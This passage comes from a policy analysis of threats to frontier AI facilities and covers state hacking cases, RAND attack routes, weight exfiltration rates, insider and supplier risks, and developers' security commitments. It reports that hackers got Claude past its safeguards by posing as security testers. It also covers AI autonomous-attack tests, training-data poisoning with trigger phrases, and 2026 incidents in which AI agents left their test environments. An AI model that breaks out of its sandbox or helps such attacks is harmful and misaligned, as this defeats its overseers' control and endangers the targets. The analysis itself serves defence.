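The Ding case is therefore not a proven act of Chinese state espionage. For a security team, it may be more worrying as an ordinary theft. The judge called Ding's scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding kept uploading files for about a year at a company with a large and experienced security staff. A trained agent in the same job, with an intelligence service's help, would presumably have done better.

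Neither case involved a state stealing the weights of a frontier model, nor did any of the intrusions into infrastructure and cloud companies. This offers little reassurance, because such a theft could go unnoticed or unreported. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and Microsoft still could not explain the loss of its key after nine months of investigation. A company that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did. A government that finds out may classify the information to protect its sources, and a state that holds stolen weights has good reason to run them in private. But silence is not evidence of a theft either, since one would expect roughly the same silence whether or not a theft had happened.

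### How AI changes the attackers

State hackers also use AI models, which affects how many operations they can run. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state. The hackers succeeded in a few cases.

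Human operators chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude one small task after another. They got around its safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defenses. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The model's results sometimes included passwords that did not work, or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check them.

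Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let other security firms look for the same hackers, and several researchers complained about that. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures effort rather than difficulty, so the hackers may still have made the hardest decisions themselves. But the campaign used a commercial model and mostly ordinary hacking tools, so other groups could probably copy it.

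Controlled tests give a better idea of what a model can do without help. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts in spring 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. No earlier model had completed all 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Because it made only 10 attempts, its true rate of completing the whole attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

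An attacker does not need a high success rate if failure has few consequences. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). But attempts on a real network would not be independent, because a failed one might alert the staff, who could then block the rest. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so it is better evidence about a small company with weak security than about a well-guarded AI facility.

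Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a far more dramatic claim at a hearing on June 11, 2026. He said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of frontier models before release. The Economist quoted him accurately, but social media users then shared the quote without its context, as if an AI had attacked the NSA.

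Warner was describing an authorized exercise on government networks, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, which relies on an Associated Press report, also calls the break-in controlled.

That corrects the rumor but leaves Warner's own claim unverified. It is a second-hand account of a private briefing, and no government agency had publicly confirmed it when International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* appeared. Nobody has published which systems the testers used or what "broke into" meant. The most important unknown is where Mythos started. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a model that begins inside one, perhaps with a user's account, has skipped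 what may be the hardest part of the attack. If Mythos started outside and crossed that gap by itself, the result would undermine a central assumption about how to protect model weights. Warner's statement is a good reason to ask for the test results, but it is too uncertain to base a security standard on.

### What the cases suggest about OC4 and OC5 attackers

Public accounts of these intrusions do not give staff numbers or budgets, so matching a case to one of RAND's attacker classes means guessing from the methods used and how long the operation lasted.

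An OC4 attacker could probably have carried out most of the break-ins, and some might have required far fewer resources. The Salt Typhoon hackers used flaws that already had patches. Volt Typhoon could find and use unknown flaws, but it often relied on published attack code. The scale of the two campaigns fits RAND's estimate that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. AI could raise that number, since RAND assumed 100 specialists for each operation, and GTG-1002 appears to have had a model do most of the labor.

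RAND's time limits fit the record less well. RAND gives an OC4 operation about a year, while Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for at least five. Keeping access probably takes far fewer people than gaining it, so a state may be able to maintain access for years even to a routine target. An AI facility designed to withstand a year-long operation could face intruders willing to wait for the next model or a later one.

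The theft of Microsoft's key is the best candidate for something beyond a routine operation. The FBI and CISA considered it highly sophisticated, particularly in the hackers' knowledge of identity systems. But Microsoft had also left an old key in service and failed to catch a compromised device, so it is unclear how much skill the hackers would have needed against a more careful company. Evidence about OC5 operations will always be scarce, because a state that spends up to $1 billion on an intrusion will spend some of it on staying hidden.

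These cases also provide little evidence of how strong defenses would perform, because none involved a facility built to SL4. The victims had unpatched equipment, stolen administrator passwords or poor monitoring, and better routine security would have stopped or exposed some of the intruders. The hackers also took emails, passwords and documents, which are much smaller than a frontier model's terabytes of data. A state that can remain in a network for five years has time to copy a large file slowly, but none of these cases shows whether it could do so without the operator noticing.

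## How could a state get in, and which routes are hardest to close?

To steal a frontier model, a state has to get into the operator's systems, reach the weights and copy them out. It might start with a stolen password or an unpatched server, as in most corporate break-ins. It could also recruit an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery, or pick up the signals a chip emits as it works. The routes through staff and suppliers look hardest to close, because every operator needs both. The defender's best chance is to stop the weights from being copied out, which is hard to do with such a large file. But the file's size doesn't protect algorithmic insights or stop an intruder who wants to alter a model.

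### RAND's 38 routes

RAND sorted its 38 routes to a model's weights into nine groups. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, misusing passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a less protected copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes a server run the attacker's code. The other four cover hard-to-reach data and networks, physical entry, supply chains, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people. RAND included a route if it found a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts testified to secret cases.

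The experts scored each route from 1 to 5, and each point stands for a 20-point range of probability that a single operation succeeds. These are some of RAND's scores, converted to percentages:

| Route | OC3 (crime syndicates and insiders) | OC4 (routine state operations) | OC5 (top-priority state operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | over 80 | over 80 | over 80 |
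| Tampering with services or equipment the company uses | 60–80 | over 80 | over 80 |
| Bribing staff | 60–80 | 60–80 | over 80 |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20 | 40–60 | over 80 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 20–40 | 20–40 | 60–80 |
| Using side channels | up to 20 | 20–40 | 40–60 |

By these scores, a routine state operation has a better than 80 percent chance of succeeding by nine of the 38 routes, and a top-priority operation has the same chance by 20 of them.

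RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained, so these figures are not the chances of stealing a model. Three steps in a row, each with an 80 percent chance of success, all succeed only 51 percent of the time (0.8³), though an attacker can often try several routes to the same step. The figures also assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, so a well-defended facility should do better.

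The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical entry, supply chains, human intelligence and side channels, where a state has the greatest advantage over a criminal. RAND suspects that its scores are too low for states. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state can also reuse a tool it has already paid to develop, so an attack may cost it much less than outsiders estimate.

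Such scores can vary a lot between studies. In 2024, the experts gave amateurs at most a 20 percent chance of planting malicious code in software that a company builds on. In a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts about the theft of algorithmic insights, and they rated software supply chain attacks as feasible even for amateurs. It is unclear how much the threat had changed, because the second group was judging a different asset and gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted to a five-point scale. The scores are useful for ranking routes, but a one-point difference means little.

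### Passwords, software flaws and staff

Ordinary hacking is a likely first step because it often works. An attacker can trick an employee, find an exposed password or use a flaw that the company hasn't patched. States also use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND's experts estimated that a routine state operation has a better than 80 percent chance of finding and using an individual zero-day, so a company can be hacked even if it installs every patch immediately.

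An AI facility gives attackers more ways in than an ordinary data center. Its software mixes proprietary and open-source code that changes quickly, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that companies often adopt AI tools faster than they can develop security procedures for them. An inference service also has to accept long, free-form text from strangers, so it is hard to define in advance what users may ask it to do. Customers may share an accelerator, and if the operator doesn't clear its memory between jobs, one customer may be able to read data another left behind. During a training run that takes weeks, an operator also has a reason to postpone security updates that require a restart.

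Staff are harder to secure than software because some of them need access to do their jobs. Researchers test and adjust the model, and administrators maintain the servers it runs on. A foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail either, or get its own agent hired. RAND considered getting an agent hired unlikely to work for criminals but very likely to work in a top-priority state operation. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

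A disloyal employee could quickly copy a model from one machine to another, because the facility's network is built to move huge volumes of data between accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own, as potential insiders too. An intruder who takes control of an agent could use whatever access the company has given it.

An operator can limit the damage from insiders by screening staff, giving fewer people access to the model, and making them use it through software that prevents copying. But someone has to maintain that software, so the operator still has to trust a few people.

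### Suppliers

A supply chain attack gets around the facility's defenses because the operator installs the tampered product itself. According to the episode summary of *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the RAND study's lead author, a computer system has millions of components, and its owner has never heard of about 98 percent of them. The percentage is a rough illustration, but with so many unfamiliar components, no operator can inspect everything it buys.

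Software attacks of this kind have already affected AI developers' tools. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for building models, through a malicious add-on called torchtriton. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge planted harmful code in repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. Guo and Tomlinson, who describe both cases, add that the cost of training encourages developers to use other people's datasets and pretrained models. Operators of ordinary data centers have no comparable need to bring in pretrained models, whose behavior nobody can fully check by reading their code.

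Tampering with hardware takes more effort, since the attacker needs access to a factory, a shipment or a repair shop. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered it much harder than a software attack for amateurs and small-time professionals. A state is better placed to do it, particularly if the factory is on its own territory. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns that an attacker could hide a backdoor in cables, cooling equipment or power systems as well as in computers, and considers components made in China especially risky.

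The pace of construction makes this worse. Demand for AI hardware has shortened product cycles and concentrated orders among a few suppliers, so a single compromised product could end up in many facilities. An operator that rejected every doubtful part would also have to wait for replacements while its competitors kept training their models.

### Side channels

A side channel is information that hardware leaks as it works, through its power use, radio emissions or timing. An attacker who measures these signals may be able to work out a secret the computer is processing, such as an encryption key. A key is a much more realistic target than the model's weights because it is far smaller. At one bit per second, a typical 256-bit key would leak in about four minutes, while the weights would take hundreds of thousands of years. To use the key, the attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted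 weights.

According to IAPS, today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against these attacks, and independent researchers have trouble checking because the designs are secret. Makers also add features that save power by switching off idle parts of a chip, and their security risks are poorly understood. In a shared facility, an attacker could rent capacity on the same hardware as their target, so they may not need an antenna near the building.

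Side channels were among the routes RAND's experts disagreed about most. A state would probably try an easier route first, but an operator that had secured its staff and suppliers would still have to worry about side channels. It couldn't fix a leak in the chip's design without the manufacturer's help.

### Management networks, power and cooling

Administrators manage tens of thousands of servers remotely, using a baseboard management controller in each one. This small separate computer lets them monitor, restart and repair the server. It works independently of the server's operating system and can change its firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. An intruder who takes over a controller can therefore avoid security tools that run on the main system and install malicious firmware, which can survive a reinstalled operating system or a new disk.

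NVIDIA, whose AI systems use remote-management controllers, warns that a compromised controller gives an attacker lasting access to every system it controls, and that the compromise can be difficult or even impossible to detect. AI facilities have more trouble restricting these controllers than ordinary data centers do, because their hardware fails every day and needs constant remote attention. Some operators also rent out whole physical servers, which might give a customer enough control to alter the firmware before the next customer arrives. Attackers could also take data out through the management network, so the operator has to monitor it as closely as the main network.

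A saboteur could also shut down a facility through its operational technology, such as the cooling controls, and an intruder who controlled the electronic doors could let an accomplice in. Dense racks need continuous liquid cooling, so an AI facility probably has less time to respond to a cooling failure than an ordinary data center. At a site like Abilene, another company manages the building, so the developer may be unable to check these controls.

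There is little public research on this route, and neither RAND nor Guo and Tomlinson cover it in detail. The US agencies' warning about Volt Typhoon and server-room cooling is stronger evidence that states are interested in this route than that an attack would make an AI facility fail.

### Links between sites

Some developers train one model across several data centers because a single site can't supply enough power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, connects sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables to work on the same model almost in real time. Guo and Tomlinson warn that such links expose internal networks to outside infrastructure, where an attacker could intercept the traffic or secretly insert themselves between the two ends. RAND's experts estimated that a routine state operation using wiretaps and eavesdropping would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of success.

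Ordinary data centers also exchange data, and encryption protects much of it from anyone who taps the cable. Sites that train a model together exchange far more data, and do so constantly, so encryption must keep up with an extremely fast link, and the operator can't slow the link down to make theft harder. At 1 terabit per second, a link could carry a 2-terabyte model in 16 seconds. An intruder at the least secure site might then be able to copy the model there, however well the operator protected the others, so the operator has to guard all the sites as if they were one facility.

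### How long it takes to copy a model out

A 2-terabyte file contains 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Copying it out over a connection of 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

| Outgoing speed | 2-terabyte weight file | 1-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | under a hundredth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 8 seconds |
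| 1 kilobit per second | about 500 years | 2.2 hours |

An operator can therefore protect the weights by capping how fast data leaves the facility. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need about six months, by which time open-weight models might have caught up with the stolen one. But Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years, long enough to copy almost ten models of this size at that speed. To prevent even one full copy in five years, the operator would have to keep all outgoing traffic below about 100 kilobits per second.

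A popular inference service couldn't work under such a cap. If 100,000 people were receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second and about four bytes per token, the service would send out 160 megabits per second, enough to carry out the weights in 28 hours. A thief who could hide the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would need about 116 days. Tight caps therefore suit training and internal research much better than public services, where the operator also has to detect unusual traffic.

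The cap has to cover every exit, including the management network and covert channels, which send data through something nobody designed to carry it. It also can't stop an employee from leaving with the model on a portable drive. A thief could also shrink the file first. Storing each weight with half as many bits, for example, would halve the transfer time and might make the model slightly worse.

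### Protecting ideas

Capping outgoing traffic does little to protect algorithmic insights. A document describing a training method takes only hours to send out, even at 1 kilobit per second, and a researcher can remember the main idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 routes by which insights could leak, six of which are specific to insights. These include questions from a friendly stranger at a conference, a former employee's memory, and a glance at someone's screen. Their experts worried most about human intelligence, or spying through people. Some routes seemed feasible for attackers of every class because they depend on the company's own mistakes, such as exposed passwords or careless handling of departing staff.

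Their main proposal is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that no single person or computer holds all of it. The separation becomes stricter at each insight security level:

| Level | How the company divides knowledge | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Basic security software |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Secure messaging, exit procedures for departing staff |
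| ISL3 | Named compartments with lists of authorized people | Monitoring for unusual staff behavior, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments, and the operating system blocks even privileged users from crossing between them | Shielded rooms, restrictions on travel and remote work |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments | Isolated facilities, separate suppliers, living quarters on site |

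The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect them to cause little disruption. The higher ones would change how an AI company works. Strict compartments would prevent researchers from combining ideas from several areas, as they often do. ISL4 also rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Even an internal assistant might reveal one team's secrets to another if it has read the whole codebase.

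The experts generally agreed that strong security is needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justify these costs. Experts from traditional cybersecurity had doubts about shielded rooms and similar physical measures, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states.

Nobody has measured how much the stricter levels would slow research, although the case for them depends on it. If compartments slowed a company's work by a quarter, the company would lose three months of progress a year, almost as much as the average four-month lead of closed models over open ones. Accepting that delay would make little sense to protect a small improvement that competitors will soon discover themselves, but it might be worthwhile to protect a few insights that could stay secret and useful for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues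 leave that choice to the companies.

### Changing a model instead of stealing it

A saboteur has less data to move than a thief, because sending in a small change may be enough to corrupt a model. RAND's 38 routes don't include poisoning the training data, so its scores don't indicate how often a state would succeed at this.

An attacker may not need to break in to poison the training data, because developers collect text from public websites and use datasets that other people have assembled. Research described by Help Net Security found that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant as the training set grows, which suggests that a huge training set offers less protection than one might expect. An attacker who had to poison 0.1 percent of a billion documents would need a million, but if 500 were enough whatever the size of the set, the same 500 would work against ten billion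 documents.

That result doesn't mean a state can plant any behavior it wants in a frontier model. Poisoned documents have to get past the developer's filtering, so an attacker may have to publish many more than need to reach the training data. The number that causes a crude effect, such as producing nonsense after a certain phrase, may be too small to make a model quietly insert flaws into the code it writes. Later training could weaken the planted behavior, and testing could expose it, though testers would have to guess the trigger phrase or find some other sign of the behavior.

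An intruder inside the facility could instead alter the training code or the weights directly. The operator can detect changes to a finished model by computing a short digital fingerprint of the approved file and comparing it with the fingerprints of the copies in use, since any change to the file changes the fingerprint. This doesn't work during training, when the weights are supposed to change at every step. The operator then has to protect the code, data and machines that produce those changes, and keep records that would let it trace a problem back to its source.

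Attackers may also be able to corrupt a model through the chip's memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses parts of a memory chip so rapidly that it flips bits in neighboring parts it has no permission to change. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that used this technique to make models running on GPUs substantially less accurate. Accelerators also produce wrong results by accident, because some defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests. An operator that regularly sees such errors might replace a faulty-looking chip without suspecting sabotage.

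## How well are frontier facilities protected today?

Frontier AI facilities can probably keep out most criminals, but not a leading state that makes them a priority. The public can't check this directly, because operators keep the details of their defenses secret, partly to avoid helping attackers. The available evidence consists of companies' promises, security standards written for other kinds of systems, and estimates by a few people who know the industry.

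### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's commitments are a useful test case because the company has said which attackers it doesn't promise to stop, and has changed that list over time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out their commitments in their own frameworks, and either company could be better or worse protected than Anthropic.

Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale separate from RAND's. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the security measures as a defense against non-state attackers such as corporate spies, but not against the roughly ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

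Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic's reason, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the weapons risk behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and they would more likely get one by bypassing the public version's safeguards than by stealing the weights.

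That reasoning fits amateur weapon makers better than a rival state, which needs only one employee to steal one copy of a model. It also means that Anthropic promises less protection under ASL-3 than RAND's SL3 would provide, since SL3 should likely stop disloyal staff. Anthropic's actual defenses may be better than it promises.

A larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, links protection against theft to three kinds of capability:

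| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses of the model | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
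| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research and complete records of AI development | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on all insiders, including the CEO |

Anthropic recommends that the industry reach SL4, the level meant to stop most routine state operations, but doesn't promise to reach it alone.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build better safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also cited RAND's view that strong protection against the top state attackers isn't yet possible and will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some cases, such as when it has a significant lead, or when all its rivals have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched.

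Competition discourages AI companies from pausing training more than from securing their weights, because a pause loses ground to rivals while security also protects a company's lead. However, strict security slows research and costs money, so competition can still push a company to do less of it than it should.

Anthropic's security schedule may also be too slow by the company's own estimates. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals last updated on October 19, 2026, says its models could plausibly automate top-level research as soon as early 2027. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements planned in its main hardening program by July 1, 2027. If both dates hold, the most valuable models will exist for several months before the program ends. The roadmap says that today's ASL-3 protections should stop most attempts to steal weights, but that Anthropic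 can't assure any particular level of protection against future attackers.

### Who checks

Anthropic mostly checks itself. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which its chief executive and the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy must approve. The policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the published report omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic set up, can also request a review.

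Even a full outside review might reveal little about security. Anthropic requires its reviewers to be experts in testing models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, which is a different skill from breaking into data centers. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether they worked. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to hire outside specialists to simulate attacks, including theft by insiders, but the policy doesn't require it to publish what they find.

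A company that checks itself can miss a failure for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a blog post about the company's report for February to July, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. The gap doesn't show that anyone could have stolen the model weights. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it, since no outsider would otherwise have known.

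### The hardening of 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) explains that its exposure had been growing faster than its defenses. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using many more autonomous agents, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

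Several of Anthropic's measures make theft harder. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Its internal services now must verify each other's identity before communicating, which should make it harder for an intruder to move from one machine to the next. The company also expanded its monitoring of individual machines.

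These changes are sensible, but some of them are basic controls that arrived only recently. If the 2026 effort introduced the default block on outgoing traffic, at least some clusters had previously allowed that traffic. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to remove permanent, high-level access to the weights and to grant temporary access only with a colleague's approval. Eighteen months later it was still reducing the number of accounts with permanent access, although the company had grown and may have been dealing with newer systems.

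The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments also exposed weak isolation, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense.

In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of the underlying machines, because it is building more of its own data centers and renting more whole servers. It had also built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security to measure how much the restrictions would slow people down. Anthropic reported that the prototype did not focus on corresponding physical controls. The company plans to run some inference in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

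Until Anthropic owns all its facilities, its security also depends on its cloud providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 essay, argues that a model's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic had committed to resist corporate espionage teams, which the essay takes to include teams at its own cloud providers. The essay argues that Anthropic probably could not stop such a team, because the providers' staff control the machines. An Anthropic employee replied that their impression was that the company was well protected even against people at partner firms who had physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights.

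Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because it depends on contracts and technical controls that neither Anthropic nor its providers publish. But the essay's main point applies to any developer that rents its computing power, as OpenAI does at Abilene.

### What ordinary certificates cover

Cloud companies and developers often cite security certificates to reassure customers, most commonly SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor assesses a company's controls against broad criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality and other qualities. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, requires an organization to identify its risks, decide how to treat them, and keep reviewing the results. Both are useful evidence of an orderly security program. But the company largely decides which systems the audit covers and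 which controls suit its risks, so a certificate doesn't show that the company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

The US government has stricter schemes for the cloud services it buys. FedRAMP assesses these services for civilian agencies, using requirements drawn from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. Its High level covers unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. The Defense Department's Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret and requires separation from ordinary commercial systems. Each approval applies to a particular service, so running an Impact Level 6 service for the military doesn't mean a cloud company has secured the commercial campus where it trains a customer's model.

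None of these schemes corresponds to a RAND security level. They are based on management practices or data sensitivity, while RAND's levels are based on which attackers a system should stop. An operator could hold all four approvals without anyone having asked whether its facility could resist an OC4 attack on a model's weights.

FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, compared widely used standards with the needs of a frontier training site. They included SOC 2, ISO 27001, SP 800-53 and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. FAI found that the standards work well for the systems they were designed for, but that some of their assumptions fail in six areas:

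| Area | Where the standards fall short |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | They concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the site, but a training cluster's heaviest traffic runs between its own chips, where ordinary inspection tools are much less useful. |
| Management systems | An intruder who takes over the tools that control servers, firmware or the network can spread across the whole cluster. |
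| Hardware, firmware and suppliers | Accelerators, network cards and switches all add firmware that the operator has to trust, and there are too few suppliers for buyers to demand much. |
| Models and checkpoints | A checkpoint is both a backup and a portable copy of the model, but the standards don't say enough about controlling access to it or detecting changes. |
| Detection and response | Monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time. |
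| Physical security and emissions | Outside classified sites, the standards rarely call for adequate protection against signals that leak from equipment. |

The cost of stopping a run could strongly discourage operators from doing so when they suspect an intrusion. Abilene's capital cost of $31.2 billion, spread evenly over five years, is roughly $17 million a day, before electricity and staff. A security team would need strong evidence before it shut down such a campus, so an intruder who kept the signs ambiguous might gain days of extra access.

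FAI says operators currently either treat an AI facility like any other data center or invent their own controls, which makes it hard for a customer or government to compare operators. It recommends starting from SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and writing a control overlay, a list of changes that adapts them to AI training. In the meantime, it says, operators should treat checkpoint storage as one of their most privileged systems, isolate the management network, and vet firmware suppliers. FAI also wants a shared vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, with a prepared response to each.

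The analysis covers the simplest case, a training-only site with one owner and one tenant. Abilene involves several firms and also serves users, so its gaps are probably wider. FAI didn't examine how well any operator has filled such gaps.

### NIST's draft

NIST has begun writing guidance for AI facilities. On July 27, 2026, it responded to the White House's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers by publishing SP 800-239, the draft by Guo and Tomlinson that divides a facility into four zones. The draft starts from NIST's existing model of a supercomputer, which has the same four zones and already has a control overlay, and identifies where an AI facility differs. For example, an AI facility's access zone handles many more kinds of users and requests than a supercomputer's, and often exchanges data with outside systems while the models are running.

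The draft sorts its threats and challenges under 14 headings, which mix attacks, accidents and legal compliance. They include dangers from suppliers, staff, firmware and links between sites, programs that break out of a virtual machine to reach another customer's data, and requests designed to use so much computing that they slow or stop the service. An attacker can carry out several of the attacks through prompts alone, by distilling a model from its answers, mapping the categories it uses to plan a later attack, or inserting instructions that override its developer's. The draft doesn't rank these threats or specify which attackers a facility should be able to stop, so an operator couldn't use it to claim a particular level of protection.

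Guo and Tomlinson pay more attention than FAI to shared facilities. They describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma", in which each party has reasons to distrust the others. Tenants want to keep their data and applications private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and the operator has to protect the facility from malicious code that a tenant might bring in. At Abilene, OpenAI is both a tenant and a model owner, and Oracle needs enough control to maintain the machines without gaining access to OpenAI's models.

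Confidential computing is one partial answer. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it, so even the operator's administrators can't read it. The draft combines this with zero trust, which means checking every request because an intruder might already be inside. A tamper-resistant component would also check each server's software before it starts. Confidential computing moves some of the trust from the cloud provider to the chip's manufacturer, whose design the customer usually can't inspect.

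The draft also recommends keeping detailed records of who has used data and models, and requiring human approval before a model goes into service. For high-security sites, it mentions capping the rate at which data enters and leaves. The draft outlines these measures but doesn't make them specific enough to test. For instance, it doesn't say how low the cap should be.

It also leaves the division of duties fairly open. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, reads the draft as making operators, tenants and model owners share responsibility for security, with the greatest emphasis on operators. That seems reasonable for firmware and networks, but less helpful when a researcher's password is stolen, since the developer may be the only party that could have prevented the loss.

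SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies and would remain so in its final form. But NIST documents tend to become binding indirectly. Wiley Rein gives the example of SP 800-53, which companies must follow to sell cloud services through FedRAMP. A government department could similarly write the new guidance into its contracts for AI services without a new law. The guidance would then bind only the facilities and services those contracts cover, and they might not cover an unreleased model that no government customer uses.

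Public comments closed on September 25, 2026, so the details may change before NIST issues a final version. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that no established standards exist specifically for AI data center security, and they describe their work as a foundation for later guidelines.

### Outside estimates

In *Security*, a talk published on May 30, 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. If she was right, most of these companies could resist an ordinary professional hacker but had not fully secured themselves against organized criminals or their own staff, and most could not have withstood a routine operation by a leading state.

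Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American AI companies to have the option of SL5 security. That role gave her unusually good contacts, but also a reason to emphasize how much work remained. She offered the estimate as her own impression and noted that companies don't publish their security levels. She didn't name the companies in each group or describe a test others could repeat.

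Thiergart said in her talk that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centers. Weights on a laptop lack almost every protection a data center can offer, including limits on outgoing traffic.

The estimate is now well over a year old and could be too high or too low. Anthropic's work since April 2026 should have strengthened its defenses, and other companies may have made similar efforts. But models have also become better at hacking and more valuable to steal, so a company with considerably stronger defenses could still be no safer. A single level for each developer also hides differences between sites. A company might meet SL3 at its own offices and research clusters but only SL2 on rented servers that hold another copy of the same model.

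## What would a facility that could withstand the most capable states look like?

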